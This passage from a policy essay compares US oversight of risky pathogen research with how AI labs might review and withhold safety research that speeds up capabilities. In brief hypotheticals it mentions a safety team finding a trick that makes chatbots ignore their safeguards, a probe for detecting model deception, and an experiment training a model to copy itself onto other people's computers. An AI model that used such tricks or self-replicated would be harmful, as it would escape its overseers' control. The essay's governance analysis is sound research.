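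These policies were never meant to stop experiments. In 2012 people mostly argued about whether journals should publish the H5N1 bird flu studies. They didn't seriously ask whether anyone should do such work until after the laboratory accidents of 2014. The 2017 framework therefore placed review before the funding decision, when officials could still refuse the money or attach conditions. Klotz and Koblentz considered the framework's principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

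Under early review, the public couldn't find out why a panel had approved a project, because grant applications are confidential. The panel also saw only the projects that a funding agency sent it, and the agency made the final decision, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) explains. An agency that wanted to fund a project therefore got to decide whether it needed outside review.

Two assessments in January 2023 found fault with the rule for deciding which research to review. Agencies had to refer work that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but the health department had never set a standard for what that meant. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set one and tell the public who carried out the reviews and how. The NSABB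 thought the framework covered too few pathogens. When the board published a draft, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that it wanted to extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Covid, for example, kills a small share of the people it infects but did enormous damage because it spreads so easily.

The Biden administration's 2024 policy merged the dual-use and pandemic rules and covered many more agents. Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), though he was disappointed at how little the public would learn about risky projects.

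People who had to apply the policy were less impressed. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but complained of undefined terms, missing federal guidance and unfunded extra work. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently, and feared that some work would move to places with less regulation.

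The policy never took effect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to replace it, to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend the rest until new rules were ready. Several experts told *Science* that the order was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By September, agencies had missed the order's deadlines (Reason, 2025), and the new rules took more than a year.

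### How the 2026 policy works

The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The policy replaces the list of pathogens with a test of whether research could lead to any of seven outcomes (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). These include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Research is "dangerous" if it could seriously harm society and either aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The government will not fund such work. Research that might produce one of the outcomes is only "potentially" dangerous and can go ahead after review.

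The U.S. Government sets out the following steps:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher states in writing whether the project falls into either category. The institution certifies that the statement is correct.
2. If the project might be covered, the researcher and a local panel weigh its risks and benefits, and plan how to avoid the banned outcomes. The panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
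3. The funding agency checks the researcher's statement and sends the project to a single national body, which should answer within 90 days. In an emergency, or where national security requires it, the limit is 30 days.
4. The agency decides whether to fund the project, on the national body's advice.
5. The local panel checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

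A researcher who wrongly states that a project isn't covered can skip most of this. The national body may therefore audit up to 25% of these negative statements each year. Suppose researchers file 1,000 of them and 20 are wrong. If auditors check the full 25% and recognise every error, they will find about five of the 20. They would also have a 76% chance of catching someone who made a false statement every year for five years. But the body could check far fewer than 25%.

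Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. An institution that files a false certificate can also face a claim under the federal law against defrauding the government. Researchers risk losing their funding even if they only fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous, which gives them a reason to avoid research that might become so.

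The national body can now look for projects that funders didn't send for outside review, which answers the old complaint that funders chose what got reviewed. But it only gives advice, and the agency that wants to fund a project still decides. Reason points out that giving that power to a board outside the funding department would require an act of Congress. Members of both houses have introduced bills to create such a board, including the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025.

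The ban applies only to federally funded research. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous work among its privately funded projects and report it each year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" a company without this funding to follow similar procedures. The ban also excludes purely computational research, including the use of software to design new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the designed pathogen in a laboratory.

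The policy is too new to judge by its results. Agencies had until 18 October to create the national body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. The local panels and guidance for each agency's own procedures are due by 16 January 2027. In early December, the health department's web page for these reviews, ASPR's *Research Reviews*, listed no reviews for 2026. According to the page, a federally funded research centre would run the national body, with details to follow "at a later date". Work that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous stays paused until the guidance and the national body are both in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

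### What the earlier reviews achieved

The 2017 framework has a longer record, but ASPR counts only four projects that went to the health department's panel between 2018 and 2024. Two studied how bird flu spreads through the air or between mammals. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, then lost the money for their gain-of-function experiments in the 2014 funding pause. The panel approved these two projects with changes after deciding that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. It rejected the pathogen-enhancing parts of the other two. NIH funded the rest of one of those and none of the other.

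The panel changed or blocked all four projects referred to it, which is evidence against the idea that it approved projects automatically. But four is a small number. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that, according to NIH officials, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list from late 2017 to mid-2024. Most of these had no prospect of creating a pandemic pathogen, so we shouldn't expect hundreds of referrals. Four may still be too few, because all four needed changes and projects that narrowly escaped referral might have needed them too.

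The public can't tell how many such projects there were, because agencies don't publish how many they considered or turned down. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they had not refused any pathogen research because of its risks. That could mean scientists proposed only safe work or that reviewers were lenient. By December 2025 the health department still hadn't acted on GAO's advice to define "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same project.

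Nobody knows whether the panel's changes prevented an accident. In its written sources, GAO found no illness or outbreak definitively traced to this kind of research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that Covid came from it. Serious accidents are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even under bad rules.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research, and that they were to stay suspended under the new policy. If all 40 stopped in the middle of 2025 and none has restarted, they have lost more than 50 project-years. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. A suspension isn't a review, but these projects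 are waiting because the government stopped them before it had reviewers ready.

### The argument over the ban

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which NIH director Jay Bhattacharya makes the government's case. He argues that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research has to watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should answer for how well they do it. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) notes that the policy is the first to explicitly ban dangerous gain-of-function research. Under earlier rules, a panel could still approve such research if it found the benefits large enough.

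The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes the government means to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases. Lipsitch has wanted tighter rules for years, but even he thinks officials could apply the new ones in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

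In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The gap under the 2017 framework was that funders decided which projects the panel saw, and no outsider checked the ones they kept back. Who would choose the members is still an open question, and it matters a good deal when the definitions leave so much to judgement.

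Lipsitch's worry is well founded, because the government has moved the weighing of risks and benefits into the ban's definition without removing it. Whether the ban covers a project depends on whether the project "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote requires reviewers to weigh those consequences against any help the research would give in developing vaccines or treatments. Two panels could therefore agree on what an experiment would produce but disagree about whether the ban covers it.

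Weighing the research's benefits against its risks is no easier than before. Seven of GAO's eight experts agreed that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

### Who would start a review at an AI lab

Frontier labs have published rules, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. Because these rules apply to models, a company can follow them without asking whether an interpretability study will help someone build the next model sooner. It is unclear whether any frontier lab also reviews its safety projects for that effect before they begin.

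A lab could start as the U.S. Government does, with a written statement from the researcher. Some projects would be easy to flag. The InstructGPT team knew they were making a model more useful, and Oesterheld's team openly tries to improve a capability. But a review before the work starts can only catch side effects that somebody foresees, so Anthropic's study of induction heads would probably have passed. In 2021 nobody had much reason to expect that researchers elsewhere would use it to design a rival to the Transformer.

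Researchers also tend to do little about the dangers they do foresee. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents able to break into computer systems. The researchers acknowledged in 57% of the papers that others could misuse their work, but they reported a concrete step to prevent misuse in only 15%. In 91%, they described how they had kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment. Some may have taken precautions they didn't write about, and most wrote before the main security conferences tightened their ethics rules for 2026. Interpretability researchers would find it much easier to overlook the dangers of their work, which are less obvious than those of a hacking agent.

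Audits could work better for AI than for biology. Nobody would release a modified virus to check whether a researcher had judged its dangers correctly, but an AI lab can compare models trained with and without a safety team's technique. If the lab did this for a random quarter of the projects whose leaders had predicted no capability gain, it would learn which teams had underestimated the gain, and by how much. The comparison would cover the effect on the lab's own models, but not what other companies might do with the idea.

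A full review of every project would use up the time that safety research is supposed to gain. Suppose a lab starts 200 safety projects a year. If it holds each one for 90 days, the target for the national body in biology, it loses about 49 project-years to waiting. If it screens every project for a week and holds only the 20 most worrying for another 90 days, it loses about nine. NIH has proposed a similar approach to laboratory safety. Its August draft (NIH, 2026) would apply its biosafety rules to all biological hazards but require less paperwork for low-risk work.

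### Who could be independent

Frontier labs need a stricter conflict-of-interest test than biology's, which requires only that a panel member have no stake in the research under review. An employee who has never worked on a project may still own shares that rise in value when the project improves the company's models. A rival's employees would gain if the project stopped, and they would learn the company's secrets by reviewing it.

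Outside evaluators are more promising. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders see sensitive data. But Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and redacted much of the evidence before publication. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would remove that reason if the evaluator also had enough staff to use it.

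A government body would have such a right if lawmakers granted it, but governments have their own interests. The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up American science and innovation with AI. If the agency responsible for the mission also reviewed risky AI research, it would have much the same conflict of interest as a health agency that both funded virus research and decided which of it was dangerous. Critics of NIH have asked for the people who review research to be separate from the people who promote it, and that separation would be at least as useful for AI.

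Companies will also want to keep reviews secret, with some justification. As a compromise based on GAO's advice to the health department, a lab could publish each year how many safety projects it had reviewed, changed and stopped, and describe the kinds of change it asked for, without revealing methods. If a lab had reviewed four projects in seven years, outsiders would at least know to ask about the projects it hadn't reviewed.

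### What would make a lab comply

Biologists obey the review rules largely because their institutions can't afford to lose federal grants. Wolinetz notes that even documents written as advice become binding in practice once NIH makes them a condition of funding. An institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must follow NIH's guidelines in all its genetic engineering work, including projects NIH doesn't fund. A government could likewise require AI companies that want public contracts to review all their research, not only the part the government buys. But the threat of losing contracts would be weak for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

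Scientific conferences have some power over researchers who want to publish. According to Happe and Cito, six leading computer security conferences reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements. That may influence academics, but rejection comes after the work is done and doesn't affect a technique that a lab keeps for its own products.

A licensing system would be stronger, and the United States already has one for about 70 especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists may work with these only in registered facilities and after the government has vetted each scientist, and those who break the rules face fines and criminal charges. Wolinetz describes this as the only actual regulation in the American biosecurity system, since everything else depends on grant conditions and guidance. It also applies to privately funded laboratories. But the rules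 are simple partly because the government can list the pathogens. Lawmakers could similarly license training runs above a certain size, or the possession of a model with a particular dangerous ability, but they would struggle to list the ideas that might speed up AI.

Without a law, a review binds a lab only as long as its managers want it to. They could make the review harder to abandon, for example by giving the panel's chair the right to tell the board of directors or an outside evaluator when the panel is overruled. This is a much weaker deterrent than the loss of five years' funding, but an executive who had to explain overruling the panel might take more care over the decision.

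### When to weigh and when to ban

Case-by-case review lets good projects through, while a ban stops bad ones without relying on anyone to recognise them. Whether review or a ban is better depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose scientists propose 100 projects of a certain type, of which 95 would each do two units of good and five would each do 100 units of harm.

| Rule | Good done | Harm done | Net effect |
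| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow everything | 190 | 500 | −310 |
| Ban everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review that stops 60% of harmful projects and 10% of good ones | 171 | 200 | −29 |
| Review that stops 80% of harmful projects and 10% of good ones | 171 | 100 | +71 |

With these figures, review is better than a ban only if it stops at least two-thirds of the harmful projects. Supporters of a ban can accept that most of the research is useful. To make their case, they would need to know how often reviewers miss a dangerous project, and four reviews in seven years are too few to estimate this. If a harmful project did only ten units of damage, even the poorer review or allowing everything would be much better than a ban.

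A ban therefore makes most sense where a mistake would be disastrous, the benefits are modest or available more safely, and people can recognise what is banned before anyone makes it. Recreating an extinct virus is easy to recognise in advance, but "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent is harder, as the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest, because the phrase covers both minor and terrible changes.

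A few AI experiments would qualify for a ban. For example, a lab could forbid its safety teams from training a model to copy itself onto other people's computers and then testing it with open access to the internet. Researchers would know beforehand whether an experiment broke this rule, and they could learn most of what they wanted by using a sealed network instead. The lab could apply the rule without estimating how many days the experiment would bring AGI forward.

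A ban on safety research that advances capabilities would be unworkable, because almost any useful study might advance them slightly and nobody can identify the serious cases beforehand. Officials enforcing the treaty that MIRI proposes would face a related difficulty in deciding what counts as an advance towards superintelligence, much as biologists now have to decide what counts as dangerous. During a global halt, the treaty's supporters could accept a broad definition that stopped some harmless work, but a lab that intends to continue safety research can't.

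A lab has to weigh any project that isn't on a short list of bans, and it could do so against a fixed allowance. Suppose it lets its safety research bring forward its own capabilities by no more than ten days a year. A team that expects its project to use six of those days must persuade the panel that the project is worth more than several others that would use one or two each. The panel only needs to know which projects make the best use of the ten days, not exactly how much harm each day does. Once a project is finished, the lab can measure how many days it actually used and deduct any excess from the next year's allowance, so a team that gives a low estimate to win approval leaves less for itself and its colleagues later.

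## Whether withholding results works

Even after a risky project is approved, a lab can still try to limit the harm by keeping the results from people who might misuse them or use them to build stronger AI. Biologists tried something similar in 2011 with two finished studies of bird flu, and found it very hard to withhold a result once a paper had been written.

### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each studied whether H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier announced his results in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*. U.S. officials asked the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, whether the papers should be published. The board could make recommendations but had no legal power over either paper (Epstein, 2025, *The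 Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

In December the board recommended that the journals publish both papers without details that could help someone misuse the work. People who could show they needed those details would receive them separately. Somebody had to decide who qualified, but according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing, partly because one team worked in the Netherlands. Another obstacle was a 1985 U.S. directive. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, it treated basic research as either open or classified, with export controls as the only way to restrict anything in between. The government couldn't realistically classify work that scientists had already done in the open.

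At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The U.S. Government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions of the papers. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority argued that the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near future, that the findings could improve flu monitoring, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse, and that existing monitoring was too weak to benefit much.

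Board member Ken Berns gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said officials had found that they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the details were harmless, since some members may have preferred full publication only because the alternative was to publish nothing.

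The U.S. Government accepted the board's advice in April, but the Dutch government was still conducting its own review, according to *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). Dutch officials saw an export licence as their only means of control, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015). Fouchier at first planned to publish without one, although CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest and got the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

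Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, kept fighting the licence requirement in court. A court sided with the government in 2013, but appeal judges annulled that ruling in 2015 because the centre had received its licence and so had no case. Three years after the papers came out, it was still unclear whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper.

The board's intervention delayed the papers by about half a year. The research itself paused for longer, because Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop this type of experiment for 60 days and then extended the pause to a year. The U.S. health department's 2013 rules for funding such work required, among other things, that scientists expect to share the results broadly. Officials could then refuse to fund research that would be too dangerous to share, so nobody would have to hide it afterwards.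 The board had also concluded that reviewers should catch these problems long before a manuscript is ready.

### How often journals stop a paper

In 2003, 32 journal editors agreed on guidelines for changing or rejecting papers whose likely harm outweighed their benefit. The editors seldom had reason to use them, according to figures in Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). The American Society for Microbiology gave extra biosecurity review to three of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of the 74,000 biology papers it received between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of the 28 on biosecurity grounds.

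Little had changed by the time of the Covid pandemic. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that only a minority of life science journals had written policies on dual-use risks, and that in the best-known disputes, editors and their advisers had eventually chosen to publish.

The low numbers could mean that very few papers were dangerous or that editors failed to recognise the dangerous ones. Rappert finds the numbers remarkable because the United States had spent billions more dollars on biodefence research, much of it on the kind of work most likely to cause concern. Nobody knows what share of submissions deserved a closer look, but if it was one in 1,000, the Nature journals would have received 74 such papers and missed at least 46 of them. Editors have persuaded some authors to remove or change details, so a count of rejections understates what journals do.

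Journals would be an even weaker filter for AI research. Authors often post a paper online before any reviewer sees it, and frontier labs publish a lot on their own websites. So the lab usually decides whether to withhold a result.

A lab can arrange managed access more easily than the biologists could, because it holds the material and can choose the readers. When Anthropic let METR study internal data in 2026 and redacted the public report, they didn't need an international body to decide who qualified. But arranging access for one evaluator is much simpler than getting a result to every safety researcher who could use it.

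### Misuse and acceleration

Publishing information about a danger sometimes protects people from it. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker first and publish the flaw once the maker has had time to write a fix. Attackers learn about the flaw, but everyone who installs the fix is safer. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered when publishing AI research would help defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) picks out two of the factors they listed: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place.

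Suppose a safety team discovers a trick that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards. Publishing it mostly helps defenders if criminals already share the trick and developers can block it within a week, but mostly helps attackers if criminals don't know about it and developers would have to retrain every model to block it. It can therefore be right to publish one paper and withhold another on the same subject.

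This reasoning applies less well to research that speeds up AI progress, because there may be no attacker to keep it from and no fix to install. Safety researchers may learn as much from the paper as anyone else and still have less time to prepare.

The type of harm also determines what a lab would have to hide. Leaving out a few details might stop an attacker who lacks the researchers' skill, but it would hardly slow a rival lab, whose equally skilled staff may need only the main idea. However, secrecy about a capability gain doesn't have to be perfect. A method for making a virus can cause a disaster if it reaches one wrong person, whereas a more efficient way to train models does less harm if it reaches one lab than if it reaches all of them.

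### Publishing by degrees

Hobbhahn and Chan want interpretability researchers to consider how widely to publish, as well as whether to publish. The smallest audience they describe is a few trusted colleagues who receive a private document. A post on an alignment forum reaches more people, many of whom care about safety. A preprint reaches academics, and a paper at a leading conference has the widest and most varied readership. A thread that spreads on social media can bring any public version to a large audience. Hobbhahn and Chan advise researchers to start with trusted readers if a result could greatly advance capabilities, because nobody can take it back once it is online.

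They worry most about basic discoveries, which could change how people design or train models. They consider detection tools such as probes less risky, and further evidence for known results less risky still. They also expect a small number of publications to account for most of the good and harm. Someone who has published five minor results without trouble has therefore learned little about the effects of publishing a major one.

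Anthropic's study of induction heads, which helped researchers design H3 and Hyena, shows how this advice would work. Under it, a few trusted readers would have seen the study first, because it was a basic discovery. They could have asked what someone trying to replace the Transformer would learn from it. But even if they had foreseen H3, removing details wouldn't have helped, because H3's designers used the study's main conclusion, which a forum post would have revealed as fully as a conference paper. Anthropic would have had to choose between sharing the study with a private group and making it public.

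Secrecy would probably have gained little time in this case, since other people were already looking for alternatives to attention. It would also have kept the finding from interpretability researchers elsewhere. Two people who discussed Anthropic's wider series of Transformer studies disagreed about whether it should have been published. One admired the work but thought publishing it had been harmful, partly because it inspired Hyena. The other thought such studies could attract many researchers to useful safety work. The first suggested recruiting them through invitation-only workshops instead, which would attract fewer people who want to build stronger models.

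Sharing work only within a private circle suits ideas better than tools. Critics of secrecy point out that software improves when many people use it and report its faults, and a safety tool's faults may be the most important thing to discover about it. Suppose a probe for deception fails on one model in 20. A lab that tries it on three models has an 86% chance of seeing no failure, while outsiders who try it on 50 other models have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

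Wide use also has a drawback. Hobbhahn and Chan compare it to leaking a test, because developers can then train their models to pass. A lab could keep a few detection tools private for final checks, but it would then know less about how those tools fail.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers for their opinions. One would publish almost all interpretability work and thought the field had bigger problems. Another thought that most research that would do direct harm if published isn't worth doing, which is close to the rule that the U.S. health department adopted for bird flu in 2013. A third wanted organisations to agree on confidentiality rules now, so that they wouldn't lose time negotiating them after an important discovery. Agreeing on rules early seems worthwhile even for people who expect to publish nearly everything, because it takes little effort. The closed network that Soares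 proposes would also depend on such rules.

In the discussion that followed, one person guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, although almost no single researcher accounts for even 0.1% of it. An opponent of stricter norms agreed that the effect could be large but thought such norms would also slow interpretability and do more harm than good overall. If both are right about the size of the effect, a frontier lab's policy matters much more than one researcher's decision about one paper.

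### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

In 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It had also held back Claude, first trained in spring 2022, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the rush of investment in chatbots by some months but couldn't prevent it.

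The policy depends on what a project is for, so it wouldn't have stopped the induction heads study, even though that study helped other people design more efficient models. A rule based on likely effects might have stopped it, but only if someone had foreseen those effects.

Seven current and former Google DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its vetting of research to protect its commercial edge, according to *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that some sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

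Delaying publication by six months is a sensible way to stay ahead of competitors, but it protects less against a dangerous discovery, which will be just as dangerous six months later unless somebody uses the time to prepare for it.

Secrecy may also make it harder for a lab to hire and keep researchers. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki, which suggests that the new publication rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. However, Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost in 2025, even though its policy is to keep capabilities research private. DeepMind's staff also blamed low morale and better offers from rivals, so the publication rules may have played only a small part.

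Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is keeping a result secret for safety or for commercial advantage, because both motives can apply to the same result. Publishing a cheaper way to train models, for example, would help competitors and could also bring dangerous AI closer. A lab can sincerely cite safety while profiting from the secrecy, so what it does with the result is better evidence of its motive than the reason it gives. Either motive could explain Anthropic's redactions from METR's report.

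| What an outsider could ask | If the main motive is safety | If the main motive is profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the lab use the method in its own next model? | only after weighing the lost time | as soon as possible |
| Can safety researchers elsewhere see it? | yes, if they agree to keep it private | no |
| Does the lab publish evidence that its products are unsafe? | yes, once it has fixed anything attackers could exploit | only if it has to |
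| When does the secrecy end? | when the danger has passed or defences are ready | when competitors have caught up |

Some of these answers are ambiguous. A lab might use the method immediately because it believes a careful company should stay at the frontier, which is Anthropic's argument for building powerful models. Hiding a product's weaknesses after fixing them is harder to justify on safety grounds, since publishing them would do little to speed up AI progress. Outsiders would also need an auditor with access to the lab's records to answer the first question, because the lab wouldn't announce that it had used a secret method.

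A company that hides a training method slows down its competitors even if its only motive is profit. But if it uses the method to build a stronger model, those competitors may invest more to catch up, and the secrecy may gain much less time than it seems to.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a result delays only the people who can't get it some other way. Commey modelled this mathematically for a lab deciding whether to release a powerful AI system that people could use for attack or defence. Sophisticated attackers can steal a withheld system, train a copy on its answers, or wait for another company to release a similar one, but the small organisations defending against them often can't.

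Commey assumes that attackers need 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute and that defenders need 1.43 years. If a group's average wait is 1/λ years, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is:

e^(−λt)

After one year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still be waiting. If both groups found the system equally useful, immediate release would therefore have given defenders more new capability by then than it gave sophisticated attackers. But release also helps casual attackers, who gain almost the full benefit because they wouldn't have made the effort to find a substitute. Each of the four policies in Commey's model, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, comes out best under some assumptions, and Commey doesn't conclude that release is better.

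One of these policies gives selected defenders the system first and releases it to everyone later. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish their preparations before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders need 1/μ years on average and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish in time is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ, the rate at which attackers find a substitute, is 0.95 per year. Defenders who need six months on average and get a six-month head start would finish in time in about 52% of cases. Even with an unlimited head start, the figure would be only 68%, because attackers would sometimes find a substitute first.

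Withholding a safety result that also advances capabilities affects rival labs, outside safety researchers and the public. Suppose rivals would rediscover the result in six months, while outside safety researchers, who have less computing power, would need two years. Complete secrecy would then delay the safety researchers four times as long as the rivals. The lab could avoid much of the safety researchers' delay by showing the result to 30 trusted outsiders, but any of them might reveal it. If each has a 1% chance of doing so every month, the secret has a 16% chance of lasting six months. With ten readers, the chance is 55%.

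A lab that withholds results may also withhold evidence of danger, which can matter more to the public than a technique. That evidence might have led to a slowdown that gained far more time than the secrecy did.

Commey wrote the model for finished AI systems, and several of its assumptions don't fit research papers. In the model, a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, but a reader can take a single idea from a paper. Even a rumour that a method works may start other people looking for it. Commey also assumes that each group's chance of getting a substitute stays constant and doesn't depend on what the others do. But researchers become more likely to rediscover a result as the rest of the field catches up, and once one of them publishes it, everyone has it.

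The lab in the model can also keep to whatever release policy it announces. A real lab has less control, because its employees take their knowledge with them when they leave. According to figures Nolan cites, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A lab can monitor how people use an AI model that runs on its own computers, and can cut off their access, but it cannot do either with an idea they have learned.

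The most important mismatch is in how harm is measured. In the model, apart from casual misuse and losses that nobody can reverse, harm depends on how far attackers' capabilities exceed defenders'. A release that helps both equally doesn't change that gap, so it adds no harm from sophisticated attacks. But a paper that makes every lab's training more efficient could bring dangerous AI closer without giving anyone an advantage. To use the model for such a paper, a lab would have to count the lost time as a harm, which could make withholding the better choice even if safety researchers learned more from the paper than anyone else.
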